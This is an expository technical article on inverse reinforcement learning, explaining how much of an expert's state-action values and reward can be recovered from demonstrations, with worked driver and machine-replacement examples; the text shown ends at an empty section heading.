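# Recovering an Expert's State-Action Values from Demonstrations in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

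## Background: demonstrations, rewards and value functions

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, the numerical score it acts to maximise, from a record of its behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, in which a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm finds good behaviour by trial and error. In the inverse problem, a competent person, conventionally called "the expert", has already done a task such as flying a helicopter or treating patients, and the learner has a log of the situations that arose and what the expert did in each. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives physicians' treatment decisions, customers' coupon redemptions and workers' choices between job offers as examples of such logs.

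The state-action value function, or Q-function, connects the reward to the expert's behaviour. For each situation and each available action, it gives the reward that the expert can expect in the long run after taking that action. A reward function covers only one step at a time, whereas a far-sighted expert chooses actions by their long-run value.

### Markov decision processes and their value functions

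The standard model of the expert's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states s, a finite set of actions a, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) for the next state s', a reward function r(s,a) and a discount factor gamma between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For a driver crossing a city, the state might be the current junction and its traffic, and the actions might be the available turns. The reward might be the negative of the number of minutes that the next stretch of road takes.

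A policy pi is a rule giving the probability pi(a|s) of each action in each state. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on. The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

r(s_0,a_0) + gamma r(s_1,a_1) + gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + ...

Discounting makes later rewards count for less and keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite. With a discount factor gamma of 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 20.

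The state value V^pi(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy pi. The state-action value Q^pi(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following pi afterwards, so the first action need not be one that pi would choose. Two Bellman equations, which carry the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, tie these functions together:

Q^pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + gamma E[V^pi(s')]

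V^pi(s) = sum over a of pi(a|s) Q^pi(s,a)

In the first equation, r(s,a) is the immediate reward, V^pi(s') is the value of continuing from the next state, E averages over the possible next states, and gamma discounts that average because it arrives one step later. The second equation averages the Q-values in a state, weighting each by how often the policy takes that action. The advantage of an action is Q^pi(s,a) - V^pi(s). For example, if turning left has a Q-value of 12 in a state whose value is 10, its advantage is 2.

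An agent that simply wants the highest expected return has a Bellman equation of its own. Write Q_opt for its Q-function:

Q_opt(s,a) = r(s,a) + gamma E[max over a' of Q_opt(s',a')]

The maximum replaces the average over the policy because this agent takes the best available action at the next state and at every state after it.

The occupancy measure d^pi(s,a) is the discounted frequency with which a policy pi visits each state-action pair. It equals the sum over t of gamma^t times the probability of being in s and taking a at time t. Some authors multiply it by 1 - gamma to make it a probability distribution. A policy's expected return is the sum of d^pi(s,a) r(s,a) over all pairs, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same expected return under any reward function.

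### Copying the expert and explaining the expert

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning. The learner treats each state as an input and the expert's action as its label, and fits a policy by supervised learning. This requires no reward and no model of the transitions. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it doesn't require the expert's actions to be optimal either. Its best-known weakness is covariate shift, a mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learned policy encounters in use. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that small errors lead the policy into states the expert rarely or never visited, where it has few examples to draw on and makes further errors.

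Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same log but looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour makes sense. A learner that needs a policy can then compute one from the reward. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy amounts to a list of turns at particular junctions, and it fails at a junction the expert never reached. A learner that has learned the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can choose a sensible route through streets absent from the demonstrations. The method also works at scale. Rawat and Rust report that researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and that recommendations based on it improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

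The field dates from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000). Ng and Russell wanted to use it to acquire skills from a demonstrator and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. They characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This set is large and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. To choose among the candidates, they looked for a reward that makes the difference in value between the observed policy and worse policies as large as possible.

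*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that can perform nearly as well as the expert without resolving the ambiguity, though it may never find the expert's true reward. It assumes that this reward is a weighted sum of known features. For driving, these might be speed and distance from the car in front. A policy's expected return is then the same weighted sum of the features' expected discounted totals. If those totals are close to the expert's, the policy's expected return is also close to the expert's, whatever the weights are.

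A reward function can be useful even when a learned policy already performs as well as the expert, because circumstances change. Arora and Doshi (2018) note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies and the learner can use it to plan again. The reward function is also useful when a robot's body differs from its human demonstrator's, because the human's best action may not be the robot's best.

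A learner can use the Q-function to measure how much return a mistake loses, by subtracting the Q-value of the action taken from that of the best action. It can also calculate the reward from the Q-function, the state values it implies and the transition probabilities, using the rearranged Bellman equation r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - gamma E[V(s')]. But a Q-function transfers less well than a reward function to an environment with different transition probabilities, because Q-values already depend on those probabilities. For example, if a bridge closes, a driver's Q-values change across the city even though the driver's preferences stay the same.

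### Softmax choice

In an ordinary MDP, the optimal policy nearly always picks a single action in each state. Logs of real behaviour, however, can show different actions in the same state. For example, a driver might turn left at a junction on Monday and go straight on at the same hour on Tuesday. A model of strictly optimal choice assigns zero probability to such a log.

A common fix is to add a small bonus for randomness. The entropy of a policy in a state, H(pi(.|s)), is minus the sum over actions of pi(a|s) log pi(a|s). It is zero when the policy always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, the log of the number of actions, when the policy picks among them uniformly. An entropy-regularised agent maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s_t,a_t) + tau H(pi(.|s_t)), where the temperature tau sets the size of the bonus. Doubling both tau and every reward leaves behaviour unchanged,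 so the temperature cannot be distinguished from the scale of the rewards using choices alone. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) therefore follows the usual practice of setting tau to 1, so that rewards are measured in units of the temperature.

Write Q* for the optimal Q-function of this agent. Its policy is the softmax rule:

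pi*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s,a)) / sum over b of exp(Q*(s,b))

Every action has some probability, better actions have more, and a lead of one unit in Q* makes an action about 2.7 times as likely as its rival. The value of a state is the log-sum-exp of its Q-values, or LSE for short:

V*(s) = LSE Q*(s,.) = log of the sum over a of exp(Q*(s,a))

Putting that value into the recursion gives the soft Bellman equation:

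Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + gamma E[LSE Q*(s',.)]

This equation differs from the one for Q_opt only in using LSE instead of the maximum. Within a single state, the difference is small. A sum of exponentials is at least as large as its largest term and at most that term times the number of actions |A|, so taking logs shows that LSE lies between the maximum and the maximum plus log |A|. For example, if a state offers two actions with Q-values of 2 and 1, the maximum is 2, LSE is about 2.31, and the upper limit is 2 + log 2, or about 2.69. For a general temperature tau, the gap is at most tau log |A|, so it vanishes as tau falls to zero and the soft agent becomes the ordinary one. At a fixed temperature, however, the gaps accumulate over time. At temperature 1, the soft value of a state can exceed its ordinary optimal value by as much as log |A| / (1 - gamma), which is nearly 14 for two actions and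 a gamma of 0.95.

In the two-action example, the softmax rule gives probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. The advantages Q* - V* are -0.31 and -1.31, and exponentiating them gives the same probabilities, because the softmax rule can also be written as pi*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s,a) - V*(s)). Both advantages are negative, which can look odd after the ordinary definition. V* includes the entropy bonus for the current state and Q* does not, so V* is higher than every Q-value whenever more than one action is available.

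For a known reward, the soft Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution. Kang proves this by showing that LSE never changes by more than the largest change among its inputs. Applying the right-hand side of the equation to two guesses at Q* therefore shrinks the largest difference between them to at most gamma times its previous size. Repeating this step from any starting guess leads to the same Q*.

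### The same equations from private shocks

Econometricians arrived at these formulas from a different assumption about the agent. Their model, dynamic discrete choice, goes back to work by John Rust in 1987, which extended Daniel McFadden's models of single choices to sequences of choices. The agent's payoff from an action is r(s,a) plus a shock that the agent sees before choosing but the analyst never sees. For example, the driver who leaves the usual route on Tuesday may have a parcel to drop off. The agent doesn't value randomness and always picks the best action, so its choices look random only to someone who can't see the shocks.

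Economists want to know preferences for much the same reason as roboticists do, to predict behaviour under conditions absent from the data. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world. Those rates have seldom changed, so past data are little help in predicting the effect of a cut. Economists used a structural model of car owners' preferences to simulate a cut. They found that lower taxes on new cars together with a higher fuel tax could leave most Danes better off, raise total revenue from cars and reduce emissions.

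Researchers usually assume that the shocks are independent across actions and periods and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve used to model the largest value in a sample. This assumption makes the two models equivalent. Kang states as a theorem that, given the same rewards, transitions and discount factor, an agent with an entropy weight of 1 and an agent with mean-zero, unit-scale Gumbel shocks have the same Q*, choice probabilities and distribution over trajectories.

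The proof needs only a comparison of the two agents in a single state. Let x_a stand for Q*(s,a).

- The entropy-regularised agent chooses probabilities q_a to maximise the sum of q_a x_a plus the entropy of q. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier to make the probabilities add up to one, gives log q_a = x_a + a constant. That is the softmax rule, and substituting it back gives a maximum of exactly LSE(x).
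- The agent with shocks receives the largest of the totals x_a + shock. The chance that one of these totals falls below a level z is exp(-exp(-(z - x_a))), up to a constant that centres the shocks at zero. The largest falls below z only if all of them do, and multiplying the chances together gives exp(-exp(-(z - LSE(x)))). The largest total therefore has a Gumbel distribution too, and its mean is LSE(x). A standard integral shows that action a comes out on top with exactly its softmax probability.

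Each agent thus values reaching the state at LSE(x) before any shocks appear. Both face the same soft Bellman equation, which has only one bounded solution. Kang adds that if the shocks have a nonzero mean, every Q-value shifts by the same amount and the choice probabilities don't change. For the standard Gumbel distribution, whose mean is about 0.58, the shift is about 11 units at gamma = 0.95.

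The match depends on the shocks being Gumbel distributed and independent over time. Normally distributed shocks give no such closed formula, and shocks that are correlated over time break the argument. Rawat and Rust call both assumptions restrictive and acknowledge that they are made largely for computational convenience. They also doubt that a preference for entropy describes human psychology, since it is unclear why a person should care how random their own policy is. They interpret the entropy term as the average unobserved payoff from the chosen actions. We cannot tell which interpretation is right from a log of states, actions and next states, because both give any such log the same probability.

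### The missing column

Both fields use a dataset of demonstrations that is a fixed list of entries (s, a, s'), where s is a state, a is the expert's action and s' is the next state. With enough entries, a learner can estimate how often the expert takes each action in the states that appear, and where those actions tend to lead. The entries don't include rewards. If they did, the learner could estimate the reward function and iterate the soft Bellman equation to find its unique solution, Q*. Without rewards, both r and Q* are unknown, and many pairs of them fit the same behaviour. The problem is to determine how much of Q* the observed states and actions settle, and what a learner has to assume to recover the rest.

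## Three meanings of "the expert's value function"

A learner has to decide which Q-function to look for before asking how much of it can be determined from a log without rewards. Papers use "the expert's Q-function" for three different functions. Each gives the long-run value of taking action a in state s under the expert's true reward r, but their definitions differ in what happens after that action.

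- Q^E is the Q-function of the policy the expert actually follows. It counts the reward the expert will really collect, so it includes the cost of the expert's own later mistakes.
- Q_opt assumes that every later action is the best one available.
- Q* assumes that later actions follow the softmax rule, and it adds the entropy bonus of every later state.

Q^E and Q_opt are equal when the expert is optimal in every state. Q* approaches Q_opt as the temperature falls to zero. If gamma is zero, the future doesn't count, so all three equal r. In general, Q^E is at most Q_opt, because no policy has a higher value than an optimal one. Q_opt is at most Q*, because a soft-optimal agent could follow an optimal policy and its entropy bonuses would never be negative.

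Suppose that a driver with a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1 reaches a junction. The turn itself earns nothing. The left road has no further junctions and earns a reward of 1 at the next step. The right road leads to a second junction, where one exit earns 1 and the other earns 0. The trip then ends. A soft-optimal driver takes the better exit about 73 per cent of the time, which gives these values for the first turn:

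| Function | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Q^E | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Q_opt | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Q* | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Turning right is worse than turning left under Q^E, because the driver will sometimes take the poor exit. The two turns have equal value under Q_opt. Turning right is better under Q*, because only a state with more than one option carries an entropy bonus. If private shocks explain the driver's choices, the second junction is valuable because the driver can respond to those shocks there. This driver turns right 57 per cent of the time, although turning left earns more reward on average.

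Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three standard models of how an expert's policy depends on the reward. An optimal expert maximises expected return. A "maximal causal entropy" expert is the entropy-regularised agent, which follows a softmax rule with Q* in the exponent. A "Boltzmann-rational" expert follows the same rule with Q_opt in the exponent. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, use "Boltzmann-rational" for a different expert, who allows for its own future softmax choices but receives no entropy bonus, so the exponent contains Q^E. At temperature 1, the experts with Q*, Q_opt and Q^E in the exponent would turn right at the first junction 57, 50 and 44 per cent of the time, respectively. A learner who inverts the softmax rule therefore recovers differences in whichever of these functions is in the exponent under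 the chosen model.

### If the log contained rewards

If the demonstrations included rewards, estimating Q^E would be an ordinary statistical problem. For each state and action, the learner could add up the discounted rewards that followed each time the expert took that action in that state, then average the totals.

Averaging works less well for a policy other than the one that produced the log. The learner must then weight each trajectory by how much more likely the other policy was to produce it, a product of one probability ratio per step. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show that the resulting error bound can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory. Methods that estimate a Q-function avoid this growth by using the fact that many histories pass through the same states.

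Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) introduced one such method, fitted Q-evaluation, in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*. To evaluate a policy pi, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. Start with any guess Q_0.
2. For each log entry (s, a, r, s'), compute a target: r plus gamma times the average of Q_0(s',.) under pi.
3. Fit a new function Q_1 to these targets by regression, then repeat with Q_1 in place of Q_0.

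If every regression were exact, the guesses would converge to Q^pi, for the same reason that iterating the soft Bellman equation converges to Q*. Small changes to the target give the other two functions. Fitted Q-iteration, an older method, uses the maximum of Q_0(s',.) instead of the average and estimates Q_opt. Replacing the average with LSE would give Q*.

Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that fitted Q-evaluation can diverge even with infinite data, exact minimisation and a one-parameter linear function class that contains Q^pi. Each round has to fit a new target function, which may lie outside the class even when Q^pi lies inside it. The usual remedy is to assume Bellman completeness, which means that the class contains the target function computed from any of its members. Choosing a richer class may not help, since the class must also contain the target computed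 from each added function.

Recent work relaxes the assumption. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) reweights the regression so that errors still shrink from round to round. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) instead requires a linear class that contains the Q-functions and a log of whole trajectories with good coverage.

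All these methods need the reward r in the target. Without it the learner has no rewards to average, and filling in zeros for the missing rewards makes the exact iteration converge to a Q-function that is zero everywhere. Even a log with rewards is incomplete if the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. The log then contains returns for that action only, so averaging them gives the value of the state but not the values of the other actions.

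### What optimal choices imply

Suppose the rewards are missing and the expert is deterministic and exactly optimal, taking action a_E(s) in state s. Then Q^E and Q_opt are the same function, Q, with state value V. Each observed choice implies only that a_E(s) is at least as good as every alternative.

Because the expert always takes a_E(s), V(s) equals Q(s,a_E(s)), and the advantage of the chosen action is zero. The advantage of any other action is at most zero. Otherwise the expert could earn more by taking that action once and then carrying on as before. The reverse also holds. If no single deviation pays, V(s) is the maximum of Q(s,.) in every state, so Q satisfies the Bellman equation for Q_opt and the expert's policy is optimal. Together, the two conditions on the advantage give

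Q(s,a) = V(s) - g(s,a), where g(s,a) >= 0 and g(s,a_E(s)) = 0.

The gap g(s,a) is the return that the expert would lose by taking a instead of its usual action.

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, turn this condition into an explicit set of rewards. Substituting it into the rearranged Bellman equation r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - gamma E[V(s')] gives

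r(s,a) = V(s) - gamma E[V(s')] - g(s,a).

They prove that a reward makes the expert optimal exactly when it has this form for some function V and some non-negative gap that is zero on the expert's actions. The set of all such rewards is the feasible reward set. The terms in V depend on the environment's transitions and amount to potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves the optimal policy the same. Only the gap term depends on which actions the expert takes.

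Setting both V and g to zero gives the all-zero reward that Ng and Russell found in every such set. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) mentions another reward that always works, 0 for the expert's action and -1 for any other, which corresponds to setting V to zero and the gap g to 1 for every unchosen action. This reward reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly but contains no information beyond which actions the expert takes.

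With 10 states and 4 actions, a Q-function has 40 entries. The formula replaces them with 10 state values, which can be any numbers, and 30 gaps on unchosen actions, which can be any non-negative numbers. The expert's choices therefore fix none of the 40 entries. A longer log doesn't help, because the reward isn't identifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

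A learner can exclude the zero reward by requiring every unchosen action to have a lower value than the expert's choice by at least a fixed margin. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) do this in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and among the remaining rewards they pick one with the smallest total absolute value. They show that if some reward makes the expert's policy strictly optimal, a sample growing roughly with the square of the number of states is enough to find a reward under which that policy is optimal. But the learner sets the margin, so the recovered gaps between action values don't measure how much value the expert would lose by making a mistake.

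Metelli and colleagues instead estimate the whole feasible set and leave the choice of a reward for later. The estimate can be wrong because the learner is mistaken about which actions the expert takes or about where actions lead. If the expert is deterministic, observing it once in each state removes the first source of error. The second contributes gamma times the error in the expected value of the next state. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the accuracy of an estimated set by its Hausdorff distance from the true one, which is small only if every reward in each set is close to some reward in the other.

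Weaker assumptions make the set even larger. Lazzati and colleagues drop the requirement that the expert be optimal in states it never reaches, since its behaviour there doesn't affect its return. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) treats the discount factor as unknown too, and admits any reward that makes the expert optimal for at least one discount factor.

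### Identical behaviour, different stakes

Two drivers always turn left at the same junction. For the first, the road to the right is slightly slower, so turning left is worth 0.1 more than turning right. For the second, the road to the right ends at a collapsed bridge, and turning left is worth 1,000 more. Their logs are identical, so either gap in value is consistent with both logs. But a learned policy that wrongly turns right once in a hundred visits loses an average of 0.001 per visit if the gap is 0.1, and 10 if it is 1,000.

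Metelli and colleagues acknowledge that seeing an expert take an action shows that the action is optimal, but not how much worse the others are. One of the two solutions they mention is to observe the expert in several environments. If roadworks delay traffic on the left road, the nearly indifferent driver soon switches to the right, while the other driver puts up with a very long delay. The delay at which each driver switches measures how much worse the right road is for that driver. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to choose such environments when the learner can observe only a limited number of demonstrations.

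The other way is to observe an expert who chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on the Q-values. Chan and colleagues prove that this can take a learner from learning nothing about the reward to learning it exactly. Their example has one state and two actions, one earning theta, an unknown positive whole number, and the other earning 0. An optimal expert takes the first action whatever theta is, so its policy carries no information about theta. At temperature 1, a softmax expert takes that action with probability 1/(1 + exp(-theta)), which is 0.73 if theta is 1, 0.88 if it is 2 and 0.95 if it is 3. Each value of theta gives a different probability, so a learner who knows the probability exactly also knows theta.

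A real log gives only an estimate of that probability, and large gaps are hard to measure. If theta is 10, the softmax expert takes the worse action about once in 22,000 choices. A log of a thousand choices will usually contain no mistakes, so the learner can conclude only that the gap is probably large. The driver who avoids the collapsed bridge would never turn right in a log of any realistic length.

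Behaviour that isn't random can still be informative if it changes with the reward. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging between two other cars and tried to infer which of four weights the driver placed on keeping to a target speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four weights, and the learner did barely better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the weight was high enough. Their behaviour provided about half of the information needed to identify the right weight.

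Randomness is not informative by itself. If a driver's hand slips at one turn in twenty, whatever the stakes, mistakes are just as frequent at the slow road as at the collapsed bridge, so we can't infer the gap in value from their frequency. We can infer it from softmax choices only because the model specifies exactly how much rarer a mistake becomes as the loss in value grows. When Chan and colleagues used the wrong model, treating simulated people with systematic biases as if they were merely noisy, the inferred rewards could be less accurate than a guess that ignored the behaviour.

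## What action frequencies reveal about values

For a softmax expert, a short calculation turns action frequencies into differences in value. Taking the logarithm of the softmax rule gives

log pi(a|s) = Q*(s,a) - V*(s).

The state value V*(s) is the same for every action in the state, so it disappears when we subtract the equation for an action b from the equation for an action a:

log pi(a|s) - log pi(b|s) = Q*(s,a) - Q*(s,b).

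Economists call this calculation Hotz-Miller inversion. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, proved a more general version, in which the private shocks need not be Gumbel. Once the analyst has fixed the shock distribution, the choice probabilities in a state determine the differences in value between its actions. Hotz, Miller and colleagues (1994), in *A simulation estimator for dynamic models of discrete choice*, describe this as a one-to-one mapping. Economists had usually solved the agent's whole planning problem again for every set of preferences they tried, and the method was originally meant to save that computation by using observed choice frequencies. Hotz and Miller used it to study married couples' decisions about contraception and sterilisation.

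Recovering value differences from action frequencies requires the expert to be soft-optimal at a known temperature tau. The log-ratio of two actions' probabilities in a state then equals the difference in their values divided by tau. If tau is unknown, we still learn which action is better, but not by how much.

The inferred values also depend on the shape of the shock distribution, especially for rare actions. Suppose an expert chooses between two actions. If the shocks are Gumbel, taking the worse action once in 22,000 choices implies a value gap about 7.2 times as large as taking it once in five. With normal shocks, the ratio is only about 4.7.

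Every action must also have positive probability, because the logarithm of zero is not finite. The softmax rule guarantees this, although a rare action can be missing from recorded demonstrations. Finally, the learner must know the probabilities. Cao and colleagues note that the observed action frequencies converge to them if the expert keeps returning to every state.

The calculation doesn't use the transition probabilities, the discount factor or anything that happens in other states. The differences still include future rewards, because the expert considered those rewards when choosing.

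### A machine to keep or replace

Consider a machine that is either good or worn. In each period its owner, who is the expert here, keeps it or replaces it. A machine that the owner keeps is worn in the next period, and a replacement is good. The owner keeps the machine with probability 0.8 when it is good and 0.4 when it is worn. The differences in value are therefore:

Q*(good, keep) - Q*(good, replace) = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386

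Q*(worn, keep) - Q*(worn, replace) = log(0.4/0.6) = -0.405

If these probabilities came from 100 observations of each state, the standard errors would be about 0.25 and 0.20. We could be confident that the owner prefers to keep a good machine, but the preference for replacing a worn one would be only two standard errors from zero.

Each difference compares two actions in the same state, so the owner's choices don't establish that a good machine is worth more to them than a worn one.

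### The level of each state

Potential shaping shows why no amount of data can fill this gap. Let Phi assign any number to each state, and change the reward to

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + Phi(s) - gamma E[Phi(s')].

We can check that the optimal Q-function for r' is Q'(s,a) = Q*(s,a) + Phi(s). Adding a constant to every Q-value in a state adds the same constant to their LSE. The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for r' is therefore

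r(s,a) + Phi(s) - gamma E[Phi(s')] + gamma E[LSE Q*(s',.) + Phi(s')].

The terms in Phi(s') cancel, leaving Q*(s,a) + Phi(s), which is Q'(s,a). The equation has only one bounded solution, so Q' is the optimal Q-function for r'. In the softmax rule, the factor exp(Phi(s)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The two rewards produce the same policy, and therefore the same distribution of logs, but their Q-functions differ by an arbitrary amount in each state.

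The converse also holds: if two rewards produce the same softmax policy under the same transitions and discount factor, they differ only by potential shaping. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, for discrete choice, and to Cao and colleagues for entropy-regularised agents. The proof is short. Substituting the soft Bellman equation into log pi = Q* - V* and rearranging gives

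r(s,a) = log pi(a|s) + V*(s) - gamma E[V*(s')].

Every reward that explains the policy has this form, with its own state values in place of V*. Subtracting one such reward from another cancels log pi and leaves a shaping term, in which Phi is the difference between the two rewards' state values. Cao and colleagues also prove that, for any choice of state values, the formula gives exactly one reward that has those values and produces the observed policy.

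We can now count what is missing. With 10 states and 4 actions, a strictly optimal expert's choices fixed none of the 40 Q-values. A softmax expert's choices fix 30 differences and leave 10 levels, one for each state. For the machine, they fix two differences and leave two levels. With a discount factor of 0.9, the following rewards all make the owner behave in exactly the same way:

| State and action | Probability | Reward if both states are worth 0 | Reward if good is worth 10 and worn 0 | Reward if good is worth 0 and worn 10 |
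|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, keep | 0.8 | -0.22 | 9.78 | -9.22 |
| Good, replace | 0.2 | -1.61 | -0.61 | -1.61 |
| Worn, keep | 0.4 | -0.92 | -0.92 | 0.08 |
| Worn, replace | 0.6 | -0.51 | -9.51 | 9.49 |

The log is consistent with two accounts of the owner's choices. In one, a good machine is worth 10, and the owner pays heavily to replace a worn machine in order to have a good one afterwards. In the other, a worn machine is worth 10, and the owner gives up this valuable asset for a large payment, as if selling it for scrap.

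The same ambiguity arises without the entropy bonus. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the same characterisation for experts whose softmax rule has Q_opt in the exponent. It also allows the reward to depend on the next state, which adds one more freedom. The reward can be raised for one outcome and lowered for another without changing the Q-function, as long as the average for each state and action stays the same, because only that average enters the Bellman equation.

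### The log-policy as a reward

Setting every state value to zero in the formula gives the reward log pi(a|s), which we can calculate without knowing the transitions or the discount factor. This pseudo-reward always fits the data. The action probabilities in a state add up to 1, so the log-sum-exp (LSE) of their logarithms is log 1 = 0. Every state therefore has a soft value of zero, so the expected soft value of the next state is also zero and the Q-function equals log pi(a|s). Applying the softmax rule to this Q-function returns pi.

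All states are worth the same under this reward, so the expert has no reason to look ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume this about the expert. The construction works for any policy that gives every action positive probability, even one with no purpose, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the expert is soft-optimal.

The pseudo-reward is usually a poor account of what the expert wants at each step, yet it ranks policies correctly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, for any two policies and any starting state, the difference in value under log pi equals the difference under the true reward. The transitions and the discount factor must be the ones the expert faced. To see why, add up the true reward along a trajectory. By the formula above, it consists of log pi plus terms in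 V*, and the V* terms add up to

V*(s_0) - gamma V*(s_1) + gamma V*(s_1) - gamma^2 V*(s_2) + ... = V*(s_0).

The V* terms after the starting state cancel on average, so a policy's expected return under the true reward equals V*(s_0) plus its expected return with log pi as the reward. We don't know V*(s_0), but it is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

For the machine, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a good machine at the start, the expected returns under log pi are:

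| Policy | Return under log pi | Return if good is worth 10 and worn 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace only when worn | -3.59 | 6.41 |
| The owner's own policy | -5.92 | 4.08 |
| Never replace | -8.47 | 1.53 |
| Always replace | -16.09 | -6.09 |

The returns in the last column are all 10 higher, so the gaps between policies are the same. A learner can find a policy that earns 2.32 more than the owner's without knowing the owner's reward. But these returns leave out the entropy bonus. If private shocks explain the owner's choices, some of the apparent mistakes were sensible responses to circumstances missing from the log, and always following the simpler policy could leave the owner worse off.

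Finding the best policy requires planning, because the most frequent action isn't always the best one. The driver in the earlier example turned right 57 per cent of the time, although both turns had the same value under Q_opt. Planning with log pi as the pseudo-reward recovers this tie. Turning left scores log 0.43, or -0.84, and turning right and then taking the better exit scores log 0.57 + 0.9 log 0.73, which is also -0.84.

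The same cancellation works when we fix the first action as well as the starting state. Under any policy, adding V*(s) to the Q-values for the reward log pi gives the Q-values for the true reward. A learner who knows the transitions and the discount factor can therefore also calculate the differences between actions in the same state for Q^E and Q_opt.

### Questions that need no further assumption

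An ambiguity in the reward matters only if it changes what the learner wants to calculate. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats data as sufficient for a purpose if every reward that fits them gives the same answer. If those rewards give different answers, no algorithm that uses only the policy, transitions and discount factor can determine which answer is correct.

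For a soft-optimal expert with a known temperature, several useful questions pass the test. We can tell which of two actions in a state has the higher Q*, and by how much. We can also calculate the soft advantage Q* - V*, which is log pi. If we also know the transitions and the discount factor, we can find the policy with the highest expected return, how much it beats any other policy by, and how much return a particular mistake loses. Statistical inference about these comparisons can start from an estimate of log pi.

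We cannot tell from action frequencies whether a good machine is worth more than a worn one, what the owner earns in a single period, or whether running the machine is worthwhile. Nor can we predict what the owner would do if the environment changed. Suppose a new model stays good when the owner keeps it. Keeping and replacing a good machine now lead to the same state, so their values differ only by their immediate rewards. An owner whose reward is log pi still keeps a good machine 80 per cent of the time. If a good machine was worth 10 before the change and a worn one 0, the owner now almost always keeps a good machine. If a good machine was worth 0 and a worn one 10, the owner keeps it about once in 2,000 periods.

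Hotz and Miller recognise this limit. To predict how an agent would respond to a new regime, the analyst must either find another agent whose observed behaviour matches what the first would do under that regime, or compute the optimal behaviour. Computing it requires the reward, and therefore some way of fixing the level of value in each state.

The pseudo-reward, log pi, is no substitute for the true reward in that case. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* tests it in a simulation with five actions, one of which has a known reward of zero. As an estimate of the true reward, log pi had a mean squared error of 3.40. A method that started from the same estimated policy but used the known reward to set the levels had an error of 0.63.

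### Continuous actions

A robot arm chooses forces and angles from a continuous range, so its expert may never take exactly the same action twice. Frequencies give way to a probability density, and the sum inside LSE becomes an integral over actions. Differences in log-density still equal differences in Q*. There is also a version for very small changes of action. Differentiating log pi(a|s) = Q*(s,a) - V*(s) with respect to the action removes V*, which doesn't depend on it:

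gradient over a of log pi(a|s) = gradient over a of Q*(s,a).

Statisticians call the left-hand side the score. It gives the direction in which a small change of action raises the expert's probability density fastest. Under soft-optimality, the same change also raises Q* fastest.

We can recover the difference in value between two actions by adding up the gradient along a path from one to the other, but this requires a reliable estimate of the gradient along the whole path. Suppose an expert steers either left or right around an obstacle and almost never straight at it. The demonstrations then show how value changes among left-hand routes and among right-hand routes, but they provide almost no data for estimating the gradient in between. A learner that matches only gradients can therefore misjudge the relative value of the two sides, even if the demonstrations clearly show how often the expert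 goes each way.

### Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning

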